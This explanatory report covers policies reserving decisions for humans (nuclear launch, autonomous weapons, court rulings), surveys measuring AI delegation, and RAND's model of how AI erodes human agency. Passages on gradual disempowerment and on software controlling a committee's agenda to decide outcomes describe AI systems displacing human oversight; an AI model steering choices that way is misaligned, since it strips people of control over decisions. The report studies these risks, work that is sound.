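In April 2023, Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House, one of them a Republican, introduced a bill that would have gone further. It would have denied federal funds for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon, or select targets for one, without meaningful human control. The bill expired without a committee vote.

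In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee revived part of the idea in its draft of the 2027 defence act. The draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted this text, most of which came from a Democratic bill. The draft left out a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed separately that month.

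| Measure | What it reserves or protects | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and French paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision on use | Declaration |
| Markey's bill, 2023 | Launch, and choosing targets for a launch | None (expired) |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Declaration |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Human action in carrying out the president's decision | Statute, but only a statement of policy |
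| Senate committee draft, 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | None yet; binding if enacted |

The annual defence act is one of the few bills that Congress nearly always passes, so it is a good place for a measure that would struggle to pass alone. But the act can also be delayed. The House narrowly passed its version in July, and Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's the same month in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. The bill's future was still uncertain in mid-November, when The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described disputes about military spending and Iran as the main obstacles. The nuclear clause does not seem to have caused the delay.

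The usual objection to a ban is that it is unnecessary, because no president wants to hand this power to a machine. A few strategists have argued that a ban would also be harmful. In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an automated response system, arguing that new weapons leave a president too little time to react. The Soviet Union built a system along these lines, known as Perimeter, but by most accounts it left the final decision to launch to officers in a bunker.

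The best-known argument against automating nuclear launch comes from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. An automated system would have needed to identify that error within minutes.

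A statute would make it harder for a future president to reverse the policy quietly, though how much harder is uncertain. War on the Rocks points out that Congress cannot directly force a disobedient administration to follow the law, and has to rely on funding, oversight and ultimately impeachment. Markey's bill was well designed in this respect because it worked by cutting off funding.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in US weapons policy

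A nuclear launch is one identifiable act, whereas an army may use lethal force thousands of times in a week. The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This does not mean that a person approves each attack. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who advises Congress on defence technology. Under her reading, a human might assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

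Suppose a commander sends out 50 drones to destroy armoured vehicles in an area of 100 square kilometres over the next six hours, after considering whether civilians are likely to be there. She has made one decision, but the drones may carry out 50 attacks, and she does not know in advance which vehicles they will hit or when. If the directive reserved each attack for a human, she or her colleagues would need to make 50 decisions over a radio link that the enemy would try to jam. Armies want autonomous weapons partly to avoid depending on such a link.

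Even the meaning of "autonomous weapons", the category that the directive covers, is in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls this lack of agreement a critical gap exposed by the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

The directive defines its procedure more precisely than its standard. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before deployment, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has gradually added reporting duties. Under the 2026 defence act, the department must notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and give the reason and expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues would also require regular updates on waivers that have no end date, since an emergency exception could otherwise last for years.

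The administration wants to move faster. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June, President Trump ordered him to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, so its wording may since have changed. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems across the armed forces, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Like Canada's directive on automated decisions, Directive 3000.09 is binding only as long as the executive branch wants it to be.

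The Senate committee's draft would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and return it to manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses. Investigators could use these records to examine a bad strike. But the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the testing office that would check the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

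The House version would require less detail. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, which would have to include procedures for identifying the commander who authorises, supervises and can end a use of force. This would help a court find someone to hold responsible. In the drone example, that person would be the commander who made one decision about 50 attacks.

### A reservation in a supplier's contract

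A company can also reserve decisions for humans through the terms on which it sells its software. Anthropic, which supplied AI models to the Pentagon, came into conflict with it in February 2026 because the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and did not think a supplier should limit military operations.

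The department then blacklisted the company. A US appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline on C4ISRNET's *A new performance evaluation metric, and long-range delivery drones* (2026).

A contract term has the advantage that it needs no legislature and can apply to every office that uses the model. The supplier also probably knows better than the customer where the model fails. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons largely on these grounds, arguing that current models were not reliable enough. A restriction based on reliability would last only until the models improved, whereas a reserved domain is supposed to hold even if the software is excellent.

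The Pentagon can also use another supplier. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at about the same time. OpenAI says its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. That ties the contract to the standard in Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate" human judgment but leaves the term vague.

The Pentagon had a serious argument that an elected government, not a company, should decide how its army fights. That argument would be stronger if Congress had made the decision. Without a statute, the dispute was between a company's policy and a directive that the Pentagon could rewrite.

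### The Geneva talks

Campaigners have called for a treaty against autonomous weapons since 2012. States have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The laws of war already require an attacker using autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. A new protocol would add specific prohibitions.

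The most common proposal is for states to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people or have unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, supports this approach, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has a similar position. Under a treaty with these rules, an army could still use an automatic system to shoot down incoming missiles.

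Support in the UN General Assembly for action on autonomous weapons has been broad. In December 2023, 152 states voted for a resolution expressing concern about these weapons, and 166 voted for another a year later. The United States supported both but opposed the 2025 resolution. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiating an instrument, according to the ICRC's statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so a government can vote for one without changing anything about its weapons.

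The talks in Geneva could produce binding rules, but only by consensus among the convention's 128 parties. Before the review conference of November 2026, an expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting treaty negotiations. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, about three-quarters of the parties, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters.

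On 21 November the conference agreed to spend up to two more years on an instrument, and the expert group can recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement", since the mandate now covers drafting an instrument and a binding treaty remains possible. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher who campaigns for stricter AI rules, complained that states had agreed just to keep talking "for the 14th year", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Nakamitsu is right that the mandate has improved, but the states that opposed binding rules in November can still block them in 2028, so the treaty is still only a proposal.

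States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, when progress within it was too slow. Most countries joined the mine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Its history shows the risk of leaving rivals out. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they decided they could no longer do without mines.

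### Court rulings

The EU AI Act treats software as high-risk if it helps a judge research facts and law or apply the law to a case, but not if it only schedules hearings or removes names from published judgments. According to the preamble, the final decision must remain a human activity, but no article of the Act requires this. The oversight duties for high-risk software of this kind start in December 2027. If an EU country let software decide small claims, a losing party would therefore probably do better to rely on the right to a fair trial or Article 22 of the GDPR than on the AI Act.

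China's rule is more explicit. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court, which directs the country's lower courts, issued an opinion that AI may assist judges but may not decide cases for them, no matter how advanced the technology becomes. Judges remain responsible for their rulings and may stop using the software at any time.

The same opinion encourages systems that warn when a judgment deviates from those in similar cases. These warnings can catch careless or corrupt rulings, but they can also make a judge reluctant to depart from the usual outcome if her superiors see the warnings. In that case, the software influences her rulings even though she makes every final decision herself, as the opinion requires.

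Colombia's rule came from a case in Cartagena, where in January 2023 a judge had to decide whether a health insurer should cover an autistic child's treatment without charging the family. He asked ChatGPT several legal questions and included its answers in his ruling for the child. The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in 2024 and found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached his decision before consulting the chatbot and had given his own reasons. The Court held that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning and that judges must be open about using it. It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to write guidelines, which the council adopted that December.

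Unusually, the Colombian test takes into account whether a judge formed a view before consulting a chatbot. It distinguishes between a judge who asks the chatbot to check that view and one who starts with the chatbot's draft, even if both sign identical rulings. But the test depends heavily on the judge's own account. The Cartagena judge had disclosed how he used the chatbot, and a less candid colleague might have escaped review.

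Other courts have learned of undisclosed AI use through mistakes. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors, such as made-up quotations. The judges later told the Senate that staff members had used AI. A human had signed each ruling, and the losing side had a written text to check.

### Comparing the three

| | Nuclear launch | Lethal force | Court rulings |
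|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | High for the launch, low for the advice before it | Low, since one human decision can cover many attacks | High for the ruling, low for the reasoning |
| Outside verification | Almost none | Little, mostly after an attack | Written reasons and appeals |
| Rivalry between states | Strong, but all sides fear an accidental war | Strong, and automation can give an advantage | Almost none |
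| Professional interest | Leaders want to keep control | Commanders want both control and speed | Judges want to keep deciding, and help write the rules |

Precise wording helps a proposal become a concrete measure, but it doesn't fully explain which proposals succeeded. A ban on automated nuclear launch would be much easier to draft than a treaty on autonomous weapons, yet it isn't law in the United States. The lack of verification may not matter much for nuclear launch, because each nuclear power has its own reasons to prevent an accidental launch and may keep a promise that nobody can check. With conventional weapons, a state that suspects its enemy of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too. Cheating may also be hard to detect, since a drone with a human operator may need only a software update to attack by itself, and inspectors might see no difference beforehand.

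The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the encouraging precedent for restricting autonomous weapons, because states agreed to it before any army had used the lasers widely. But blinding soldiers had limited military value and armies had other ways to achieve the same thing, whereas autonomous drones could replace expensive weapons and scarce soldiers.

Courts do not face this problem, because slow rulings do not put a country at risk of losing a war. The rule reserving rulings for humans also protects the position of the judges who must comply with it, and in China and Colombia judicial bodies wrote it themselves. That makes such rules easier to adopt, but it does not show that they serve the public. Someone who has waited three years for a judgment about unpaid wages might prefer a quick decision by software that they could appeal to a judge.

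### If AI prepares all the options

The main objection to reserving the final decision for humans is that little may be left to decide by then. Suppose software compares 20 possible responses to an attack on a border post and shows a general only three, all air strikes. If she would have preferred one of the other 17, such as closing the border and negotiating, the rule has not protected her judgement, even though she made the final decision.

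One reply is that the person making the final decision can still refuse. This works where doing nothing is possible and usually safer. In 1983, Petrov only had to decline to treat the alarm as real, and he didn't need a better list of options to do that. The reply works less well in court, because a judge has to rule for one side or the other. Reserving the final decision for a human therefore protects least in court rulings, where such rules have made the most progress.

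A person also needs some reason to doubt the software before refusing to act on it. Petrov had a view about what a real attack would look like, and Soviet ground radar did not confirm the satellite warning. A president who has a few minutes to decide, and only one AI system for information, may have no basis for refusing. This is a reason to prefer the 2022 declaration, which covers "informing", to the Biden–Xi statement. It also supports more modest requirements, such as a second source of information that does not rely on the same software, or a display that always includes the option of not acting.

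Defenders of these rules also argue that a named person who could face a court martial or a reversal on appeal has a reason to examine the software's proposals. That is true if she has the time and knowledge to do so. Otherwise she is mainly there to take the blame, and the organisation can automate the rest of the process with less risk to itself.

Some structural risks would remain even if people examined every option carefully. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's submarine example, a human president who feared losing the ability to retaliate could decide, even after long reflection, to escalate early. Reserving the launch decision for humans guards against a machine starting a war by mistake, but a human could still start one because it seemed prudent.

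The number of people involved also matters because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, soldiers can refuse an order. If 50 drones replace a commander's 300 soldiers, a human still decides to use force, but the number of people who could refuse falls from 301 to one. The ICRC has proposed limiting how long an autonomous weapon may operate, how large an area it may cover and how many attacks it may carry out. These limits are meant to protect civilians, but they would also restrict how much force one person can authorise at once.

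## Measuring who decides: adoption statistics and human-influence indices

An army that replaces 300 soldiers with 50 drones can work out how many people could still refuse an order, but nobody can do the same for an economy. Statistical offices publish figures on how many businesses use AI, but not on how far those businesses let it settle questions that people used to settle. Researchers have proposed indices of human influence to fill this gap, and in April 2026 RAND, an American research institute, published a mathematical model of what to count.

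### What official surveys ask

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "in any business function", which also covers simple tasks like drafting emails, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In autumn 2025, about 10% of businesses answered yes to the old question. From December 2025 to May 2026, 17% to 20% answered yes to the new one. The share of businesses using AI is unlikely to have nearly doubled within weeks, so most of the increase probably came from the new wording.

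Other statistical offices ask similar questions.

| Office | What the question covers | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, old wording | Producing goods or services, past two weeks | About 10% (autumn 2025) |
| US Census Bureau, new wording | Any business function, past two weeks | 17–20% (December 2025 to May 2026) |
| Eurostat | Any of several listed AI technologies, in firms with at least ten employees | 20% (2025) |
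| Statistics Canada | Producing goods or delivering services, past 12 months | 12% (spring 2025) |
| UK Office for National Statistics | Any of several listed AI technologies | About 23% (autumn 2025) |

Eurostat's list has one item for AI that automates workflows or assists in decision-making, so a firm ticks the same box whether the software makes a decision or advises the person who does.

The US Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), which includes an AI supplement, is more detailed. It lists 15 business functions, including human resources and finance, and asks which of them use AI. It also asks whether AI has performed a task that an employee used to do and, if so, whether the number of such tasks was small, moderate or large. The Bureau's definition of AI mentions "decision-making", but no question asks who makes the decisions.

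### Two insurers with similar answers

Suppose two insurers, Cedar and Elm, each receive 100,000 claims a year. Cedar's employees decide every claim and use AI to summarise files, transcribe calls, translate documents, draft letters and schedule inspections. Elm uses AI only to decide claims. Its software settles 90,000 by itself and passes the other 10,000 to employees.

| | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|
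| Used AI in any business function | Yes | Yes |
| AI performed a task previously done by an employee | Yes | Yes |
| Number of such tasks | Moderate | Small |
| Claims decided without a human (not asked) | 0 | 90,000 |

Both insurers would give the same answer to the basic question, and the more detailed one ranks them in the wrong order because Cedar has automated five tasks and Elm only one. The Census Bureau also asks how AI has affected total employment. Elm's answer will be a clue if it has dismissed its claims staff, but if it has moved them to sales, it can truthfully report no change.

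Adoption figures are still useful because they set a rough upper limit on how much a country could have delegated to AI. If hardly any businesses use AI, the country cannot have delegated much to it. This limit becomes less informative as adoption rises.

### Why nobody collects the figure

There is no agreed unit for measuring decisions. Suppose a bank's software screens 1,000,000 card payments of £50 each, while its staff decide 10,000 mortgage applications of £200,000 each. Software then makes 99% of the bank's decisions by number but about 2.4% by value, because the payments total £50 million and the mortgages £2 billion, and both figures are correct. Statisticians have solved similar problems before. A consumer price index combines the prices of bread and cars, and it works because everyone accepts the same weights. The lack of a unit makes a single index of delegation difficult, but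 a statistical office could still count how many mortgage applications software refuses.

Businesses may also not know the answer. The Census Bureau lets them answer "Do not know" to several of its questions, including whether they use AI. The person filling in the form may work in accounts and not know how the recruitment team shortlists applicants. In the Bank of England's survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, mostly because other companies had supplied it. But a bank doesn't need to understand a model to know whether an employee looks at a mortgage application before the bank refuses it. Interviews with a few dozen firms could establish whether they can answer such a question. When the Census Bureau tests its business questions, it already asks people how they reached an answer and whether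 they would need to check records or consult a colleague.

The time businesses would spend answering is a weaker explanation than it first appears. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) says the survey samples about 1.2 million businesses and takes each around nine minutes to answer. The version with the AI supplement takes about 20 minutes. If a tenth of the sample responded, as happened with an earlier AI supplement, and an extra question took 30 seconds, asking it once would take 1,000 hours of business time nationwide. Asking for actual numbers of decisions would take far longer. The Bureau accepts estimates and says its survey does not replace more comprehensive ones that require company records.

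Statisticians also dislike changing their questions, because a change makes years harder to compare, but they can add a new question and keep the old one. The American figures show that an office will accept a break in the series once the old wording covers too little. Adoption figures are already hard to compare. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) gives two figures for finance: 21% of firms in a government survey from early 2025, which also included real estate, and around 75% in the survey by the Bank of England and the FCA.

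In the FSB's survey, financial authorities that already monitor AI described many of the same problems, which weakened their monitoring but did not prevent it. They lacked agreed definitions of AI and had difficulty with comparability, cost and scope. Most of their data collections were voluntary, and only just over half of the supervisors that collected data published aggregate findings.

The best explanation is probably that no one outside finance has a legal need for the figure. Governments calculate inflation partly because pensions and contracts depend on it. The EU has a formal target for 75% of businesses to use AI, cloud computing or big-data analysis by 2030, so Eurostat's adoption figures have an official use. The British adoption plan likewise calls wider use of AI in finance "a strategic imperative". For a government with such a goal, an insurer that starts using AI counts as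 progress whether it resembles Cedar or Elm. A labour ministry or a data-protection authority might care about the difference, but no law seems to require either to report it.

### The British financial surveys

The Bank of England and the FCA are the main exception. In their 2024 survey of 118 firms, 55% of AI use cases involved some automated decision-making, and 2% were fully autonomous. The report also counts semi-autonomous systems, which can make a range of decisions but are designed to leave critical or ambiguous ones to human oversight. It gives their share as "24% of those", which is about 13% of all use cases if "those" refers to the 55%, or 24% if it refers to all use cases.

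The regulators published their next survey on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the full survey, which included detailed questions on AI agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), the regulators asked these firms what kinds of authority they had given their agents.

| Authority of the agent | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Supports a human decision | 80% |
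| Acts within set rules | 46% |
| Acts by itself but needs human approval for some actions | 22% |
| Starts and carries out actions with little human involvement in real time | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows. These categories would usually distinguish Cedar from Elm, which is a big improvement on the general surveys.

The 2% figures for full autonomy in 2024 and 2026 measure different things. The 2024 figure is a share of *use cases*, while the 2026 figure is a share of *firms* using a particular type of AI, so a firm with one autonomous agent counts the same as a firm with a hundred. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also warns that the regulators changed the questions and surveyed a different group of firms, and that the results describe only those that took part.

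The 2% represents about two firms, and their size matters too. The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those that firms considered highly important, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). If the two firms were among those ten, broad autonomy could affect much more of British finance than if they were small brokers.

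The sample is also small. Even if the 105 firms had been a random sample of the sector, a result of two firms would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to nearly 7%. An increase to 5% in the next survey might therefore be due to chance.

The survey is more convincing on which decisions firms are reluctant to delegate. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to within a year. But this covers only agents, and a firm might not count an older credit-scoring model as one, even if it refuses thousands of loans.

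### Usage data from an AI company

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts a sample of conversations with Claude into automation, where people hand over a task with little further involvement, and augmentation, where they work on a task with the model or use the model to learn or check something. Automation made up 43% of conversations in the first report, in early 2025, about 49% that September, and around 45% in data from November. Among businesses that build Claude into their own software, the share was 77%.

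These data record what people did, so they don't depend on an accountant guessing what the recruitment team does. They are also published much more often than the British survey. But the categories of automation and augmentation don't show whether someone delegated a decision. Asking Claude to translate a recipe counts as automation, though Claude decides nothing important. A conversation in which a manager spends an hour discussing whom to dismiss and then follows Claude's advice may count as augmentation.

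The data also cover only Anthropic's products, and the company can change the method or stop publishing. A statistical office could ask all the large AI companies for similar totals, but the companies don't see what their customers do with an answer, so an insurer, for example, would still have to report whether anyone reviewed a claim.

### Proposed indices of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues called for research to estimate how far disempowerment has gone. One measure they suggested, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, comes close to measuring delegation. It would need a definition of "major" and a way to tell who mainly made each decision.

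Existing economic statistics are easier to get. Kulveit and colleagues treat labour's share of US GDP, and the roughly 70% that consumers spend, as signs that the economy still runs mostly by and for people. AI could lower either figure, but wages also depend on trade, rents and union power, so a fall in labour's share would not show that AI was the cause. The figures could also stay the same while people lost influence. If a company kept all its staff but let software choose its suppliers and investments, its wage bill would not change. If the government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, consumer spending could remain high even though few people worked.

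Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a scenario in which people lose influence but still live well. Traditional statistics would show a thriving economy in that scenario, so an index of human influence has to measure something other than prosperity.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or permanently weaken human civilisation, represents effective human agency as a number from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). The paper describes this number as conceptual shorthand and gives no formula for it. It usefully distinguishes how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it permanently. A country that delegates a great deal to AI might still be able to reverse course, while one that delegates less might struggle to do so if it has closed the schools that train people to do the work.

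The paper also argues that to have meaningful agency, people need to be able in practice to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates, but they don't need to supervise every action. This is a serious objection to counting decisions. If parliament freely chose to automate parking permits and could change its mind next year, the number of human decisions would fall sharply but people would lose little influence. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND model, said in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that AI had in many ways increased his agency, since he could now build software he couldn't have built before. A delegation count is therefore only a proxy for lost influence, and probably a better one for important decisions than for routine ones.

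### Decisive coalitions on a five-member committee

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, proposed something more precise. Their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group that can settle a question if its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive once any member left. They propose three metrics:

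- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or how the power to decide is spread across groups
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, in particular how many members are human

Suppose five people decide by majority vote how to spend a city's building budget. Any three of them can settle the matter, so there are ten minimal coalitions, each with three humans. The five groups of four and the full committee can also decide, which makes 16 decisive coalitions in total.

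According to Moon and Boudreaux, AI can reduce human agency in three ways. One is *human disenfranchisement*, in which fewer people take part. If the city automates some of the committee's work and cuts it from five members to three, a majority takes two votes instead of three, and the number of minimal winning coalitions falls from ten to three. Everyone who votes is still human, so an observer who checked only for non-human voters would miss the change.

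In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power themselves. If they take over some of the five seats, the ten minimal coalitions change as follows:

| Seats held by AI | Only humans | Mixed | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first AI seat removes the most human-only coalitions, reducing their number from ten to four. With two AI seats, humans still have a majority, but they can win without AI support only if all three agree. A simple count of seats would not show these effects, because it would have human influence falling by a fifth with each AI seat.

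The table assumes that each AI member votes independently. If the city filled two seats with copies of the same model and they always voted alike, they would need only one human to win. No coalition could include just one of them, so only four of the ten minimal coalitions could form. Three copies would win every vote, even though the table would still show nine mixed coalitions. An index would have to record which systems share a model, for the same reason that financial supervisors want to know this about trading firms.

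The third mechanism is *AI agenda control*, in which AI influences which options people see. Suppose all five members are human again, and they rank three possible projects like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1 and 2 | School | Clinic | Road |
| Members 3 and 4 | Clinic | Road | School |
| Member 5 | Road | School | Clinic |

Software chooses which two of three projects a committee will vote on. The projects are a school, a clinic and a road. The committee would choose the school over the clinic 3–2, the clinic over the road 4–1, and the road over the school 3–2. The software can therefore make any of the three projects win without casting a vote.

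The committee still has ten minimal coalitions of three humans, so its formal voting rule shows no change. To show the software's influence, one has to count it as a participant whose agreement every project needs, so that each minimal coalition consists of three humans and the software. This correction is reasonable, but someone has to notice that the software chose the options and record what it left out. Boudreaux called agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people would not know about the excluded options.

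### The end state and participation thresholds

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state of the erosion, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. In the example, this would happen if the city abolished the committee and let one AI system choose every project. But the condition alone doesn't show that AI has taken over, and whether it is alarming depends on who is in the coalition. A human jury that must be unanimous also has a single minimal coalition, made up of all its members. Conversely, a committee of five AI systems that votes by majority has ten minimal coalitions, though no human has any say.

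To prevent such an outcome, Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas, such as democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure. If every decisive coalition on the city's committee had to include at least one human, AI could hold up to two of the five seats. If every coalition had to include at least two humans, AI could hold only one seat. The city could instead keep three AI members and require four votes to approve a project, so that no project could pass without a human vote.

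This is more precise than a general promise of human control, since anyone can check the threshold by reading the committee's rules. But like other rules that require a human, it does not ensure that the person contributes anything.

The model also fits committees much better than most settings where AI is spreading. A committee has a list of members and a voting rule. When a company hires someone, a ranking program, a recruiter and a manager may all influence the result, and there is no written rule for whose agreement is decisive. Moon and Boudreaux claim that their metrics apply to a wide variety of decision-making processes. That seems mathematically right, but to apply them to hiring, a researcher would have to infer each participant's power from records of many decisions.

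Boudreaux suggested more practical signs: how often people override a recommendation, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. RAND is also developing "agency audits", which governments, companies or researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. These would be more like safety tests than national statistics. They might show that a model tends to narrow people's options, but not how many city committees had started using it.

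### What a statistical office would need

An office would do better to begin with a few important kinds of decision than with an index for the whole economy. Loan refusals, rejections of job applicants and dismissals are good candidates because existing laws define them reasonably well. For each kind, the office could ask businesses how many such decisions they made in the past year and in how many an employee looked at the case first. Ranges would be enough at the beginning, since an answer of "fewer than 10%" or "more than 90%" would still show whether a business was closer to Cedar or to Elm.

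To calculate RAND's metrics, the office would also need to know who took part in the decision, whose agreement was required, and who or what chose the options. Interviewing a few hundred organisations in detail would be more realistic than asking a million businesses for this information, and repeating the interviews with the same organisations every two years would show change over time. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which depends on keeping people with the necessary skills. An interviewer could ask how many employees could decide claims if the software stopped working for a month.

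Employees are another source. For decades, Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, has asked workers whether they can choose or change the order, speed and methods of their work. The answers give some idea of how much people decide in their jobs, and Eurofound could add a question about whether software now makes decisions they used to make. Asking workers avoids relying on managers, who may not know or may prefer not to say. But such a survey misses everyone whose job has disappeared. If Elm dismissed most of its claims staff, the few who remained might report plenty of discretion over their difficult cases.

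The statistical office would have to require answers or accept that the businesses that delegate the most may not respond. The American survey is voluntary. A legal duty to respond would probably need a ministry or regulator to explain how it would use the figure.

### Signs of official interest

British financial regulators have come closest to giving such a reason. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, published in June 2026, observed that firms were moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. It found that regulators needed to monitor this shift, according to Banking Dive. In November the FCA told regulated firms that they should be able to show how much autonomy their AI systems have, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. If firms have to know this anyway, reporting it should take little extra work. The regulators could then publish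 the number of loans or claims that software decided, instead of the number of firms that use an agent.

No statistical office appears to collect RAND's metrics or to have committed to any other index of human influence, so these remain proposals. Moon and Boudreaux suggested that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes a widely used framework for managing AI risks, could also measure the composition of coalitions. There is no public sign that the institute plans to do this. Its framework is voluntary, so adding the metric would give companies a common definition but would not oblige them to report a figure.

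## Checking whether the human still decides

A survey can measure how many loan refusals an employee reviewed before they were issued, but not whether the review changed anything. An oversight duty works only if the overseer notices when the system is wrong, can act on it, and intervenes often and correctly enough to improve the results. The EU AI Act's oversight duty does not guarantee any of this.

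### What an overseer adds

Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit applications and gets 100 of them wrong. The table compares three caseworkers, each checking all the decisions alone. Each catches some of the 100 errors but also reverses some of the 900 correct decisions.

| Overseer | Errors caught | Correct results reversed | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
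| Ines | 40 (40%) | 9 (1%) | 4.9% | 69 |
| Jonas | 40 (40%) | 45 (5%) | 8.5% | 105 |
| Petra | 70 (70%) | 90 (10%) | 16% | 120 |

Petra catches the most errors, yet her final results still contain the most. The software produces nine correct results for every wrong one, so even a modest rate of false alarms adds many errors. If *e* is the software's error rate, an overseer who catches a share *c* of errors improves the results only if she reverses less than *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*) of the correct ones. Jonas would have to reverse less than 4.4% of them.

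The limit gets stricter as software improves. If the software made only 20 mistakes in 1,000, Ines would catch 8 and add about 10, so even she would do slightly more harm than good.

This calculation gives all mistakes equal weight. If a wrongful refusal makes someone lose their home and a wrongful payment costs the state a little money, Petra may be the best of the three, provided most of her reversals turn refusals into payments.

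### Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. None required anyone to test, before a system went into use, whether people could oversee it.

Green argued that most evidence suggests people can't oversee algorithms effectively. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often departed from risk scores, but mostly to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining the software's recommendations did not reliably help, and sometimes made people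 trust wrong ones more.

Green also objects that oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable and shift the blame. When Detroit police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. By the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the people who chose to use such a system more responsible than the officers who relied on it.

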